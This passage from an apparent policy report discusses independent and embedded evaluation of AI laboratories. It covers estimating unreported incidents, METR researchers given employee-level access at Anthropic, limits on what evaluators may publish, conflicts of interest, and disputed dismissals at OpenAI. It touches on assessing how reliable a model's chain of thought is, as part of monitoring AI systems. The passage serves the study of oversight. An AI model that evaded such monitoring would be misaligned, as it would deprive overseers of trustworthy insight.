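An authority that receives direct reports could compare them with a database to estimate how many incidents both miss. Suppose the authority has 60 incidents on file, the database has 40, and 24 appear in both, with both using the same definition of an incident. The database then contains 40 per cent of the authority's cases (24/60). If it also contains 40 per cent of all incidents, there were about 100 in total, of which 24 appear in neither source. The true number is probably higher, because a spectacular break-in is more likely than a minor one to appear in both.

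### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An outside tester usually examines a finished model for a limited time and on the developer's terms. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch training, question staff and see how managers respond to warnings. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, had to leave out OpenAI's response to the early warnings. An evaluator already embedded at OpenAI could have asked at the time why the evaluation was continuing.

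In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar commitment days later. On 29 September both companies signed a White House accord that includes independent evaluation, but the accord is voluntary.

The details were harder to agree on. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would have employees observe the evaluators at work, and another would stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators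 it already knew could decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

Anthropic has gone further in practice. By mid-October it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove information in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its permission to publish.

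The exception for architecture could matter a great deal when METR assesses how reliable a model's chain of thought is. METR might be able to publish its conclusion but not the technical facts other researchers would need to check it.

Six people can also examine only a small part of a large company's work. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and regards the arrangement as a pilot. METR can still decide what to examine first, which would otherwise be up to a developer.

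Embedded evaluators may also have financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic will pay the first embedded evaluator it named, Faculty, which is part of the consulting company Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which several evaluation organisations opposed this kind of overlap, saying that whoever is embedded in a laboratory should have no other major commercial ties to it. Non-profit evaluators with their own funding avoid this conflict but may not be able to afford many staff.

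OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who both co-wrote the position paper on monitoring chains of thought, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, and outsiders can't tell which version is right. Either way, embedded evaluators will learn less if staff think they could be fired for talking to them. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.
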